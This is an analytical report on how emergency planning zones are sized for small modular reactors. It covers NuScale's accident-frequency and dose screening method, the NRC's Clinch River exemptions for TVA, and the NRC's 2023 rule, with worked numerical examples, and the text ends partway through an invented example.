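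A dose of 200 rem, enough to cause serious early injury, is at least 40 times the protective action guides. A severe accident could therefore pass the test and still expose people beyond the site boundary to doses at which officials would want them to shelter or leave. The 1978 task force accepted the same possibility beyond ten miles, where responders could expand an existing offsite plan. NuScale expects responders to expand the plant's onsite plan instead. In 2018 it added that local governments would probably have general disaster plans, which neither the NRC nor FEMA would review.

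#### Several modules at once

Sharing a pool and a building could turn one accident into several. NuScale keeps a multi-module sequence if it meets three conditions:

- The starting event affects several modules or spreads from one to another.
- It directly disables the safe shutdown of more than one module, or a shutdown function that they share.
- The sequence has a frequency of at least 10⁻⁷ per module-year, with the same allowance for uncertainty as before.

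Earthquake sequences are exempt from the frequency condition. Separate random failures that happen to coincide in different modules do not count.

Only accidents that have passed the single-module screening reach this step. This is reasonable for an accident that begins in one module and spreads, because the combined event must be rarer than the original.

Applying the threshold to each module rather than to the whole plant matters more, because people nearby are exposed to every module. If an accident's frequency is just below the threshold in each of 12 modules, it would happen somewhere on the site about once in 830,000 years. NuScale counts by module because the 1978 task force counted by reactor, but sites at that time usually had only one, two or three reactors.

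#### How finely to divide the accidents

The threshold applies to one sequence at a time, so the result also depends on how analysts divide accidents into sequences. Suppose a certain kind of pipe break leads to core damage with a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁷. It passes as a single sequence, but if analysts divide it into four equal sequences, each has a frequency of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and passes only if the uncertainty is large enough.

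NuScale limits this problem by defining sequences at the level of whole systems. If a cooling system can fail in ten different ways, all ten belong to the same sequence. The definition also follows an industry standard for risk assessment, so an applicant has less room to choose a convenient one.

### One accident carried through the steps

In 2018 NuScale illustrated its dose calculations with an example in which a pipe carrying reactor water out of the containment breaks outside it. If the valves that should close the pipe also fail, the containment cannot hold back the release. All the numbers in the example are invented.

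Suppose the estimated frequency of the accident is 4 × 10⁻⁸ per module-year. That is below 10⁻⁷ but above 10⁻⁸, so the applicant considers the uncertainty in the estimate. The 95th percentile is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is above 10⁻⁷, so the accident stays in the analysis. The pipe serves only one module and the break does not affect the others, so there is no multi-module accident to add. The accident is classed as "more severe" because the release bypasses the containment.

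The applicant then calculates the release, and may subtract material that sticks to the inside of the pipe or settles in the reactor building. The applicant may also account for everything operators could do to limit the release. Over a year of weather conditions, the chance of a dose above 200 rem is 20 percent at 0.1 miles and 0.05 percent at 0.2 miles. If this is the plant's only core damage sequence, the chance falls below the 2018 limit of one in 1,000 just short of 0.2 miles. The site boundary is at 0.1 miles, so the zone has to extend beyond it.

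Suppose better data on the valves narrow the uncertainty, so that the 95th percentile falls to 8 × 10⁻⁸ while the estimate stays the same. The second step then excludes the accident, so nobody calculates its dose. If no other accident requires a larger zone, the zone ends at the site boundary. A person standing there would still have a 20 percent chance of receiving more than 200 rem if the accident happened.

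### How bad, and how likely

The 1978 task force mainly considered how far dangerous doses would reach once a core had melted. The alternative is to consider how often such doses would occur. A worked example in NuScale's 2018 report shows the difference, using made-up figures for three accidents with a combined frequency of 8.55 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

The 2018 test uses a weighted average. For each accident, the analyst multiplies its frequency by the chance that it would cause more than 200 rem at a given distance. The analyst then adds the results and divides by the total core damage frequency:

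*chance of exceeding 200 rem, given core damage = (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃) ÷ f(total)*

Without the division, the sum is the yearly frequency of exceeding 200 rem. The last two columns of the table give that sum, first for NuScale's example and then for a plant where every accident is a hundred times rarer:

| Distance (miles) | Chance given core damage | Yearly frequency | Yearly frequency if accidents are 100 times rarer |
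|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.03 | 8.7% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.06 | 5.9% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.13 | 0.5% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.2 | 0.0002% | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ |

With a limit of one in 1,000 given core damage, the zone extends to about 0.15 miles at both plants. Making every accident a hundred times rarer does not change this distance, because the factor of 100 cancels out when dividing by the core damage frequency. With a yearly limit of 10⁻⁷, the zone at the first plant ends between 0.06 and 0.13 miles, and the second plant needs no zone.

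The approved method first uses yearly frequency to decide which accidents count, then applies a dose test to those that remain. At the safer plant in the example, the three accidents would have yearly frequencies of 8 × 10⁻⁸, 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first test would exclude the two rarest, which are also the two most likely to cause doses above 200 rem. This will often happen, because a severe release usually requires more things to go wrong than a mild one.

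#### The same threshold at a much safer reactor

One of NuScale's two reasons for choosing 10⁻⁷ is that this threshold captures the range of release frequencies that the 1978 task force took from the Reactor Safety Study. But the reactors in that study had a core melt frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 500 times the threshold, so it would have excluded only a small tail of very rare accidents. For a NuScale module, the threshold is slightly higher than the total frequency for all causes except earthquakes.

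Therefore, none of the 225 sequences in the 2018 report can have an estimated frequency as high as 10⁻⁷. At most nine can exceed 10⁻⁸, because ten would add up to more than the total. At least 216 would drop out without any check of their uncertainty. Whether the remaining nine or fewer also drop out would depend on the width of their uncertainty ranges.

If all the severe accidents drop out of the analysis, the applicant does not have to calculate their releases or doses, or study the uncertainty in those calculations. The size of the zone then depends on the design basis release, in which the containment leaks but does not fail, and on any earthquakes and other risks that remain.

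NuScale's other reason is that the threshold leaves a margin below the NRC's goal of less than one large release in a million years of operation per reactor. The comparison is loose, because the goal limits the total frequency of large releases, while the threshold applies to each sequence separately. A hundred sequences just below the threshold would add up to nearly one in 100,000 per year. This does not matter much for NuScale, whose total is so low, but it would matter for a design with more moderately rare accidents.

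#### The case for each test

The test based on core damage can enlarge the zone when a plant becomes safer. In NuScale's example, the most common accident is also the mildest. Eliminating it would make the plant safer, but only the worse accidents would be left. The chance of exceeding 200 rem at 0.13 miles, given core damage, would therefore rise from 0.5 percent to nearly 8 percent, and the zone would grow a little. A yearly test avoids this problem, and it fits the argument that planning has less expected benefit where accidents are rarer.

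A test based on core damage is much less sensitive than the yearly test to errors in the estimated accident frequencies. If every frequency in the example were a hundred times too low, the zone would still end at 0.15 miles. Under the yearly test, the same error could make a plant that needs a zone appear not to need one. The choice between the tests therefore depends a good deal on how reliable the frequency estimates are.

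NuScale could make a strong case without relying on the frequency cut-off to exclude rare accidents. One of its modules produces about a twentieth of the heat of a large reactor and holds correspondingly less radioactive material. In 2018 the company calculated doses for several example accidents, including one in which the release bypassed the containment, and found them within the limits at the site boundary. The approved method allows an applicant to make this kind of argument but does not require it if all the applicant's accidents fall below the cut-off.

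### What the NRC staff questioned

The staff sent NuScale a set of questions in March 2019, and NuScale (2019) answered them that May. Three of the questions were about the use of accident frequencies.

#### A risk assessment for an unbuilt plant

The staff thought that existing guidance for reviewing a new plant's risk assessment was not sufficient for sizing a zone. It asked NuScale to show that the assessment would be good enough for that purpose and to explain how uncertainty about an unbuilt design would affect the thresholds.

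NuScale replied that the applicant would have to show this later, using the NRC's general guidance on the quality of risk assessments. It acknowledged that no applicant could draw on operating experience, because the design is new, or check the model by walking through the plant, because it has not been built. NuScale did not change its report in response, though the 2022 version requires anyone using the method to have a technically acceptable assessment of all hazards and operating modes.

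The uncertainty check in the 2022 version addresses part of the staff's concern. It covers uncertainty in the model's inputs, such as how often a valve sticks, but it cannot reveal an accident sequence that the analysts never thought of. For that, NuScale relies on a separate review of the assumptions and possible omissions, and on a qualitative review of the plant's defense in depth, neither of which produces a distance for the zone.

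#### Earthquakes

In 2018 NuScale planned to screen accident sequences caused by earthquakes first by the plant's strength. It designed the plant for ground shaking of 0.5 g, or half the acceleration of gravity. Analysts would drop a sequence if they were 95 percent sure that the plant's chance of failure at 1.67 times that shaking, or about 0.84 g, was no more than 5 percent. They would estimate a sequence's frequency and screen it like any other only if it failed this test and the applicant did not change the design.

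The staff objected that the commissioners had approved this test for certifying designs, not for sizing emergency zones. It also noticed that the test changed whether earthquakes counted. Every structure in NuScale's design passed the test, so the method excluded earthquakes. But by NuScale's own estimates elsewhere in its application, earthquakes were frequent enough to exceed the threshold that applied to every other cause. The staff wrote that it could not find the method acceptable if earthquakes had been excluded.

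The omission mattered because an earthquake is one of the few events that could damage many modules at once. NuScale's list of possible structural failures included failure of the building's crane, which could damage the module beneath it, and of the building's walls, which could affect all 12 modules.

NuScale defended the test on several grounds:

- Earthquake records cover only about 300 years, so estimates for shaking rarer than once in 10,000 years are very uncertain.
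- An earthquake strong enough to damage the plant would also wreck roads, bridges and communications. A plan made in advance would then be much less useful than a national response that took the damage into account.
- The NRC had given large plants the same ten-mile zone whether their earthquake risk was high or low.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the cause of a core melt matters once analysts exclude accidents based on their frequency. Leaving out a frequent cause can then make the zone smaller, even though the cause made no difference to the task force's curves.

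Damaged roads are a stronger argument against planning for evacuation than against emergency planning in general. Even when bridges are impassable, it helps if residents know to stay indoors and officials know who makes the decisions. NuScale agreed that authorities should still attempt sheltering or evacuation after a strong earthquake.

By 2022 NuScale had replaced the test with the separate, confidential screening. The company says the screening covers both fairly frequent weak earthquakes and rare strong ones. Earthquake-induced accidents that pass the screening go on to the dose calculation, and for some sites they may determine the zone.

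#### Large releases

The staff also asked why the method had no separate limit for large releases, since the NRC has goals for both core damage and large releases. NuScale answered that a large release cannot happen more often than core damage, so limiting the frequency of core damage also limits the frequency of large releases.

This is correct as arithmetic, but it means the method screens mild and catastrophic accidents using the same threshold. A regulator who wanted to be more careful about the worst accidents could set a lower threshold for those in which the containment fails.

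The staff also pointed out that NuScale had stopped describing certain ways for the containment to fail as "not physically credible" in its design application, but still used similar language in the zone report. NuScale revised the passages, and the 2022 version requires each applicant to show that these processes do not occur, do not break the containment, or do not change the release much.

#### Other kinds of reactor

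A revision in August 2020 extended the method to all advanced reactors, including those not cooled by water. In April 2021 the staff replied that the report had hardly changed to accommodate these reactors. Core damage has no useful meaning for many of the designs, and some have no conventional containment, so neither the frequency threshold nor the sorting of accidents into less and more severe would work. Risk assessments for such reactors also count accidents for the whole plant and group similar sequences. NuScale (2021) withdrew the extension.

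The final version is even narrower, covering only NuScale's own design and close variants, with up to 12 modules in a pool below ground, a design earthquake of 0.5 g, and safety systems that work for 72 hours without power or operators.

### What changed between 2018 and 2022

The revisions made the method stricter in some respects and looser in others:

| Part of the method | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
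| Frequency screening | Several bands, one of them set relative to the plant's own total core damage frequency | Fixed threshold of 10⁻⁷, with an uncertainty check down to 10⁻⁸ |
| Defense in depth | Analysts rate it for each sequence in an intermediate band, and a poor rating keeps the sequence in | One qualitative review of the whole plant |
| No accident with an intact containment passes | Analysts add back the most likely one | Nothing added; the design basis release is enough |
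| Earthquakes | Drop out if the plant can withstand 1.67 times its design earthquake | Separate confidential screening |
| Spent fuel pool | NuScale rules it out for its design | Each applicant must show that it meets set criteria |

The change in frequency screening matters most. A threshold set relative to the plant's total accident frequency falls as the plant becomes safer, whereas a fixed threshold can leave a safe enough plant with no accidents to analyze. NuScale explained in 2018 that it wanted a wide enough range of accidents to keep the method focused on consequences, and that a single cut-off was less suitable for a design with such low risk.

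Analysts could also use the 2018 ratings for defense in depth to keep a rare accident in the analysis. They scored each sequence in the intermediate band on five layers of protection, from preventing the starting event to limiting the release. A sequence could be dropped only if no layer scored low, or if one did and at least two others scored high. The ratings were not fully independent of the risk assessment, since several used its frequencies. But a sequence could lose points for relying on manual action by operators or for damaging the core within an hour, regardless of its overall frequency.

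The 2022 version requires a review of the same five layers for the plant as a whole, to confirm that the design does not rely too heavily on any one of them. This is closer to how regulators usually assess defense in depth, and NuScale had admitted in 2018 that there was little precedent for assessing it sequence by sequence. The drawback is that weak defenses against one accident no longer bring that accident back into the calculation.

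It is less clear whether NuScale changed the 200-rem test. In 2018 it published the test's limit of one in 1,000 and a worked example, but it withheld both in 2022. The public 2022 version gives only the example's answer, which is now about 0.03 miles instead of 0.15, so either the test or the example must have changed.

### What the approval covers

In October 2022 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed with the NRC staff that the method was acceptable, and NuScale issued the approved version that month. The NRC had already accepted a similar approach for the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site.

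The NRC approved a method for calculating the size of a zone but did not set the size of any particular one. An applicant still needs a risk assessment that includes local hazards, weather data for the site, and dose calculations for whatever accidents remain, and the NRC must then review the result. NuScale has said that most US sites could have a zone ending at the site boundary, but the NRC did not rule on that claim when it approved the method.

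The NRC certified the 50-megawatt design in January 2023. By then NuScale had moved on to a 77-megawatt module, which the NRC approved in May 2025. NuScale's first US customer was to be Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of community-owned utilities that planned six of the larger modules at Idaho National Laboratory. The group and NuScale canceled the project in November 2023, after its expected electricity price rose sharply and too few utilities signed up.

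In September 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority and ENTRA1 Energy, NuScale's commercial partner, announced an agreement for up to six gigawatts of NuScale plants. The larger module has a more powerful core than the one used for the 2018 figures, so an applicant would have to recalculate both the accident frequencies and the doses.

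## Clinch River: a smaller zone allowed in principle

Nearly three years before it approved NuScale's method, the NRC agreed that a plant at one site in Tennessee might need no offsite zone. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had applied in May 2016 to put two or more small modular reactors on its land beside the Clinch River in Oak Ridge. It had not yet chosen which reactor to use. About 860 people lived within two miles of the site and about 186,500 within 14 miles.

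TVA wanted an early site permit, which lets a company settle questions about a site before it commits to a design. Kristine Svinicki, then chairman of the NRC, said at a hearing in August 2019 that the permit would resolve several environmental, siting and emergency planning issues but would not authorize building or operating a reactor.

TVA described a surrogate plant instead of a specific design. The surrogate combined features of four water-cooled reactors then under development: BWXT's mPower, NuScale's module, Holtec's SMR-160 and the Westinghouse SMR. A single unit could produce up to 800 megawatts of heat, and the whole site up to 2,420.

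### Two emergency plans

TVA submitted two outline emergency plans, one for a site-boundary zone and one for a zone of about two miles, and would choose between them once it had a reactor. The agency's staff reviewed both in the NRC's *Clinch River Early Site Permit, Phase B Safety Evaluation* (2018):

| | Site-boundary zone | Two-mile zone |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions from the rules | 25 | 2 |
| People in the zone | No residents | 856 residents, and up to 197 people at a campground |
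| Public alert system and evacuation time estimate | Not required | Required |
| Offsite response | General state and local disaster plans | Dedicated radiological plans, as in a ten-mile zone |

TVA argued that with a site-boundary zone, the plant would pose roughly the same danger to the surrounding area as an ordinary industrial or chemical plant. It promised to work with the Tennessee Emergency Management Agency on a joint response plan for the site, which would become part of the state's general disaster plan. Local responders would therefore have some preparation, but neither the NRC nor FEMA would have to find it adequate.

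The existing rule allowed case-by-case zones for reactors below 250 megawatts thermal. TVA needed exemptions because its larger units exceeded that limit. The NRC had licensed three small or gas-cooled plants, Fort St. Vrain, Big Rock Point and La Crosse, with five-mile zones. In August 2015 the commissioners had told the staff to write a general rule for small reactors and to use exemptions for any applications that arrived before the rule was finished. Seabrook's owner had also tried to get an exemption. TVA argued that special circumstances justified the exemptions because a smaller zone would serve the purpose of the ten-mile rule equally well.

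### The dose and frequency criteria

TVA asked the NRC to approve a method for sizing the zone, which a later applicant would apply to a real reactor. Analysts would start with every core damage sequence above 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year in the plant's risk assessment, then sort the accidents into groups:

| Accidents | Which ones count | Test at the edge of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis accidents | Those in the later license application | Dose below 1 rem over four days |
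| Less severe core melts | Those with the containment intact, and scenarios above 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | Dose below 1 rem over four days |
| More severe core melts | Those above 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year in which the containment fails or the release bypasses it | Less than a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding 200 rem, given core damage |

The staff accepted the dose tests because the tests followed the reasoning of the 1978 task force. The staff concluded that a site-boundary zone would protect people as well as a ten-mile zone does at a large plant, since both zones are based on the same protective action guides.

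The two are not quite equivalent, because TVA would calculate the 1-rem dose in average weather. For its design basis results, the task force assumed weather that disperses the plume poorly, and the staff wrote that the ten-mile zone exists to cover excessive doses "under unfavorable atmospheric conditions". A reactor that produced 0.8 rem at the site boundary in average weather would pass TVA's test, but on a still night the dose could be well above 1 rem. NuScale's approved method partly addresses this with a separate limit of 5 rem in unfavorable weather.

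The frequency thresholds seemed reasonable to the staff, but it would not review them for approval until it had the risk assessment for an actual design. The NRC accepted the method without settling which accidents the method would cover, the question that had stopped the staff in 1997.

### The example calculation and the borrowed data

In 2017 the staff asked TVA whether any reactor within its limits could meet the criteria. TVA answered with an example based on a 160-megawatt design, the smallest in its range, with the same heat output as NuScale's original module. The calculated doses at the site boundary and at two miles were far below 1 rem for design basis accidents and for the more probable core melts.

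The design had no accidents in the more severe group, so TVA had nothing to compare with the 200-rem test. The example did not show what would happen if the containment failed. The staff thought an applicant who chose this design could probably justify a site-boundary zone, but cautioned that the example did not necessarily show that any of the larger designs could have a zone smaller than ten miles.

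TVA then put together a release meant to cover the whole range. It used three source terms from reactor vendors, two for the 160-megawatt design and one for an 800-megawatt design. For each isotope, it took the largest of the three releases in each period of the accident, added these amounts together, and raised the total by 25 percent to allow for unfinished designs.

Suppose three accidents release 10, 4 and 7 curies of an isotope on the first day and 20, 35 and 15 curies over the next three days. The second accident has the largest total release, 39 curies. The composite combines 10 curies from the first accident with 35 from the second, for a total of 45, which the margin raises to about 56. TVA ran its full composite through the dose calculation, and the result met the criteria.

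The composite lists 71 isotopes and totals about 200,000 curies, most of it xenon. The 1978 task force had expected hundreds of millions of curies to escape if the containment of a large reactor burst. An 800-megawatt reactor produces about a quarter of the heat of a large one, so size explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the difference apparently comes from the containment, which seems to hold in all three of the borrowed accidents. The composite is a cautious estimate for accidents in which the containment holds, but its 25 percent margin is far too small to cover a containment failure.

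The staff proposed making the composite a condition of the permit. A later applicant that wanted to use the exemptions would have to show that the release used to size its own reactor's zone did not exceed the listed amounts. If the chosen reactor failed the criteria at two miles, TVA would have to submit a new emergency plan.

The condition is strict for accidents included in the analysis because it applies to the release of each isotope. It does not cover accidents that the frequency thresholds exclude, so the later review of those thresholds still matters a great deal.

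### What the staff knew about the reactors

To show that its circumstances were special, TVA described how small reactors in general would differ from large ones:

- Core damage would be at least a thousand times less frequent. This was a design goal.
- Some designs have no large coolant pipes or no coolant pumps, which rules out accidents that start with their failure.
- The core would generally stay under water for more than 96 hours in a design basis accident. At a large plant it can be exposed within seconds.
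- In some designs, even a more severe accident would take over 27 hours to expose the core.
- There would be more than four times as much coolant for each unit of power.
- A smaller core contains less radioactive material, and passive features would remove more of it from the air inside the containment.

The staff agreed that the four designs "may result in significant reductions" in risk. The slower accidents and smaller cores fit the task force's reasoning about consequences better than the frequency goal does. A later release also gives responders more time to improvise, if the plant's operators recognize the accident early and warn them.

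TVA's strongest claim was that no "credible event" could exceed the criteria beyond the site boundary. The NRC staff wrote that it could not evaluate this claim without a reactor design. The staff still recommended the exemptions, reasoning that the later applicant would have to prove the claim.

The staff also had to address a change in the EPA's guidance. The 2013 edition of the agency's manual on protective action guides said that planning zones are unnecessary where "it is not possible for PAGs to be exceeded off-site", but the EPA removed that sentence in 2017. The staff decided that the principle still held, because the manual continued to base the size of a zone on the greatest distance at which doses might exceed the guides. But even the deleted sentence was stricter than TVA's method, which allows such doses in accidents below the frequency thresholds.

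### FEMA and the local governments

In February 2017 the NRC asked FEMA two questions about TVA's two-mile plan: whether anything about the site would seriously hinder offsite planning, and whether the exact size and shape of the zone were acceptable. It did not ask about the more radical of TVA's two proposals, the site-boundary plan, because that proposal included no offsite radiological plan for FEMA to assess.

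FEMA replied that June with concerns, which the NRC sorted into nine issues and answered one by one. On the first question, FEMA worked with Tennessee's emergency agency and found no physical obstacle to planning for a two-mile zone or evacuating it if necessary. This finding concerned the roads and terrain around the site, not whether two miles was far enough. The commissioners later acknowledged accepting the two-mile zone despite FEMA's objections.

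State and local governments were more favorable. Tennessee's emergency agency, Anderson and Roane counties, and the city of Oak Ridge wrote letters supporting the project. Unlike Seabrook's owner, TVA did not have to get around an unwilling government.

However, these governments did not yet know what they would have to do. TVA said its two plans needed "significantly different levels of emergency planning support", and put off formal agreements until it had chosen a plan. The letters show support for the reactors and willingness to take part in planning and exercises, but they are weaker evidence that local officials would have been content with no dedicated offsite plan.

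### The intervenors and the spent fuel pool

The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League asked to join the licensing case as an opponent, as did the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy and the Tennessee Environmental Council in a joint petition. The joint petitioners challenged the exemptions because TVA had not considered a fire in the spent fuel pool, where used fuel is stored under water. If a pool loses its water, the fuel may overheat, catch fire and release radioactive material outside the reactor's containment.

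The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy warned that the exemption could let TVA reduce or eliminate its duty to plan for evacuation after an accident or terrorist attack. The objection pointed to a gap in TVA's method, which sorted severe accidents by core damage frequency even though a fire in the spent fuel pool need not involve the core. NuScale's later method covers the pool separately.

In October 2017 the licensing board refused to hear this challenge. It found that the groups had misconstrued TVA's request, and it later denied their motion to reconsider, according to the NRC. TVA was asking for approval of a method, not a particular zone for a particular reactor, so it was hard to argue that a specific accident would reach beyond the boundary.

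The board did admit a related complaint that TVA's environmental report had left out the consequences of pool fires. The commissioners upheld that decision, according to a later board order. The groups could therefore raise pool fires in the environmental review but not to challenge the emergency planning exemptions.

### The 2019 decision

On December 17, 2019, the commissioners authorized the permit and upheld the exemptions. Commissioner Jeff Baran dissented in part (Vietti-Cook, 2019, *Staff Requirements*). He would have accepted the two-mile zone but not one at the site boundary.

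The majority replied, in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, that it saw "no basis for such a result". It reasoned that if the commissioners trusted the method enough to overrule FEMA on the two-mile zone, they had no reason to reject a smaller zone that the same method produced.

The two zones differ in the preparations they require as well as in size, which weakens this reply. A two-mile zone still requires sirens, an evacuation study and dedicated state and local plans, which responders could extend in a worse accident. A site-boundary zone requires none of these, so an error in the risk assessment could lead to more harm.

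The majority also acknowledged that the size of the zone for small reactors "raises important policy considerations". On the same day it approved a proposed general rule and invited public comment, so Clinch River received its exemptions before the public had commented on the underlying policy.

A month before the decision, USNIC, ClearPath and Third Way (2019), an industry council and two advocacy groups, called TVA's approach an important precedent and urged the NRC to accept it for advanced reactors not cooled by water. TVA itself said that it had no plans to build a reactor and wanted to keep its options open, Utility Dive reported.

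### The reactor TVA chose

TVA eventually chose the BWRX-300, a boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi that was not among the four designs used to define the surrogate plant. TVA applied for a construction permit in April and May 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *TVA Applies to Build Nuclear Reactor on Abandoned Clinch River Site*. The NRC staff finished its safety evaluation in June 2026, and the agency held a hearing in Oak Ridge that August.

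The NRC approved construction at the end of September 2026, after a 14-month review that finished four months early. TVA will need a separate operating license before it can load fuel (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026).

The permit covers one reactor with an electrical output of 300 megawatts. At the usual ratio of about three units of heat to one of electricity, the reactor would produce roughly 900 megawatts of heat, more than the 800 that TVA had assumed for its largest unit. The higher output alone does not rule out the 2019 exemptions, because the permit condition limits radioactive release, not power. But other things being equal, a larger core has more radioactive material to release, and the composite included no data from this design.

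In 2019, both TVA (2019) and the NRC staff expected the review of a construction permit or combined license to set the size of the zone. The agency's 2026 announcement mentions neither a planning zone nor the exemptions. TVA's new environmental report incorporates the early site permit by reference, as the NRC noted in its environmental review, but this does not commit TVA to a small zone because the exemptions were always optional. TVA could also use the NRC's 2023 rule, which covers reactors up to 1,000 megawatts thermal and allows a smaller zone without an exemption.

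By either route, the NRC must still find TVA's emergency plans adequate for the finished plant before it issues the operating license. If TVA relies on the exemptions, it must supply the risk assessment and show that the BWRX-300's releases stay within the composite. If the zone extends beyond the site boundary, Tennessee and the local governments will also need dedicated plans, which FEMA will have to review.

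### Approving the principle before the figures

There was a practical reason to decide early. In 1993 the NRC staff had promised developers guidance on emergency planning while they could still change their designs, and the Clinch River permit gave TVA a numerical target before it selected a reactor. The approval was also conditional. Before operating a plant with a smaller zone, TVA would have to prove that the plant qualified, and a design goal alone would not be enough.

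The order of the decisions nevertheless favored the applicant. The NRC settled the main question of principle in 2019 by accepting that a plant meeting the dose criteria needs no dedicated offsite plan. Opponents then had no specific reactor to criticize, and the staff could answer doubts about accident frequencies by pointing to a later review. That review is likely to concentrate on whether the BWRX-300 meets the criteria, which leaves less room to ask whether meeting them justifies having no dedicated offsite plan.

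## The NRC's 2023 rule: a zone scaled to each reactor

The Clinch River exemptions applied to one site. For other developers, the NRC wrote a general rule, section 50.160 of its regulations, which took effect on December 18, 2023. A developer who uses it calculates how far from the reactor an accident could give people more than 1 rem, and considers whether protecting them would require prompt action planned in advance. If the results are favorable enough, the zone ends at the site boundary or the plant has no zone.

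The NRC preferred a rule to further exemptions because applicants cannot easily predict the outcome of an exemption request, and the public has little opportunity to take part. The NRC published its proposal in May 2020 (NRC, 2020) and received 2,212 submissions, of which 2,087 were form letters or variations on them. The staff sent the commissioners a final draft in January 2022. The commissioners approved the rule in August 2023, eight years after telling the staff to write one.

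### Who may use the rule

The rule is optional, and a developer may still plan under the older requirements. It is open to:

- small modular reactors, meaning power reactors that produce up to 1,000 megawatts of heat per module
- power reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, such as helium, liquid sodium or molten salt
- certain new facilities that do not generate power, such as plants that make medical isotopes

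*Final Rule*, the staff's paper to the commissioners, attributes the late addition of the words "per module" to a commenter who had found the limit ambiguous (Dorman, 2022). Four 900-megawatt modules would each qualify, even though together they would produce more heat than a typical large reactor. Reactors not cooled by water have no power limit. But eligibility does not guarantee a small zone, because the applicant must still do the dose calculation, and a larger reactor has more material to release.

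Large water-cooled reactors, which include every power reactor the ten-mile zone was designed for, cannot use the rule. The NRC explained that these reactors already had a working framework and that their owners had "not expressed a clear interest in changing" it. In 2014 the NRC staff considered a similar approach for operating plants but advised against it because the change would take significant resources and create uncertainty.

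### The two-part test

Under section 50.33(g)(2), the zone includes only places where "pre-determined, prompt protective measures are necessary" and where the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours, "considering accident likelihood and source term, timing of the accident sequence, and meteorology".

The 1 rem figure is the lower end of the range at which the EPA advises sheltering or evacuation. The dose includes both radiation from outside the body and the continuing dose from inhaled material. The 96-hour period matches the EPA's early phase of an emergency, which generally lasts up to four days. Analysts must assume that nobody evacuates, moves away or takes shelter during that time, so an applicant cannot shrink the zone by assuming a good response.

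The 2020 proposal had based the zone on a "spectrum of credible accidents", and commenters asked what "credible" meant. The staff dropped the word, reasoning that an applicant's safety analysis must already establish which accidents are credible and that the NRC reviews this separately. The final rule refers to "accident likelihood" instead, which is clearer about what analysts should consider. It still lets them leave out accidents that are rare enough, but does not define how rare that is.

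A small core or fuel that retains its radioactive material helps the applicant by reducing the source term. Applicants may either calculate doses across a range of weather conditions or assume weather that disperses the plume poorly, in which case they must show that the assumption is unfavorable. The rule therefore leaves open whether a reactor may pass on average weather alone, as it could under TVA's method for Clinch River.

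#### "And" or "or"

The proposed rule had only the dose criterion. Some commenters thought a dose formula alone should not determine the size of the zone, so the staff added the criterion about prompt protective measures, which describes what a planning zone is for. But because the rule joins the two criteria with "and", the addition can only make a zone smaller.

Baran (2023), in *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0001*, welcomed the second criterion and asked the staff to change "and" to "or". The choice affects only one kind of accident:

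| Dose beyond the site boundary | Time before people need protection | Zone with "and" | Zone with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 rem | Short | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 rem | Long | No | Yes |
| Below 1 rem | Short or long | No | No |

Joining the criteria with "or" could in principle also create a zone where doses stay below 1 rem, but the NRC says that prompt measures are necessary only where the dose criterion is met. The disagreement is therefore about slow accidents with large releases, which Baran thought the staff intended to cover. The final rule kept "and", so a reactor whose accidents would give neighbors far more than 1 rem can operate without an offsite zone if the release would take long enough to begin.

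How much time officials need depends on the case. The NRC presumes that prompt measures are necessary, and the applicant has to show that offsite officials would have the time and ability to act without an advance plan. The NRC cites its 1988 rule on low-power testing as an example, where it treated ten hours between the start of an accident and a major release as reasonable. Some designs behind TVA's surrogate plant would take more than 27 hours even to expose the core in a more severe accident, so they have a good chance of meeting this standard.

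Two things weaken ten hours as a precedent. The 1988 analysis concerned reactors running at low power, where accidents are less likely and would release less radioactive material. A release from a reactor at full power might require officials to protect more people over a larger area. The ten hours also start when the accident begins, not when operators recognize it, so if operators take four hours to understand what is happening, officials have six hours left to act.

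### How likelihood enters the calculation

The method is in the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors, Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2023), known as Regulatory Guide 1.242. Applicants may propose another method, but this is one the staff has said it will accept. Likelihood comes in at four points:

1. Applicants start from the accidents in the plant's safety analysis, including some more severe than the plant's safety systems must withstand. They may leave an accident out because it is too unlikely.
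2. Before leaving it out, they consider the uncertainty in its frequency. If the average estimate is below the cut-off but the upper end of the range is above it, they should consider including the accident.
3. They combine the remaining severe accidents, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and calculate the chance of exceeding 1 rem at each distance.
4. They keep a record of the sequences below the cut-off and use them to check for "cliff edge effects", where a slightly rarer accident would be far worse, and for adequate defense in depth.

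The guide doesn't set a number for the cut-off. NuScale's approved method uses one in ten million per module per year, but another applicant could propose and defend a different figure. Applicants must consider accidents that involve several modules, and their risk assessment must cover outside hazards such as earthquakes, every mode of operation and all significant sources of radioactive material. This is broader than NuScale's first proposal, which excluded earthquakes on the basis of the plant's strength.

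Applicants may also exclude an accident from the dose calculation if the release would start late enough, or deliver a harmful dose slowly enough, for officials to respond without a predetermined plan.

#### An invented reactor

Suppose a reactor has three possible accidents and the applicant sets the cut-off at 10⁻⁷ per year:

| Accident | Estimated frequency | Upper estimate | Time to release | Dose at the site boundary |
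|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of cooling | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 hours | 3 rem |
| Pipe break, containment holds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 hours | 0.4 rem |
| Pipe break, containment fails | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 hour | 20 rem |

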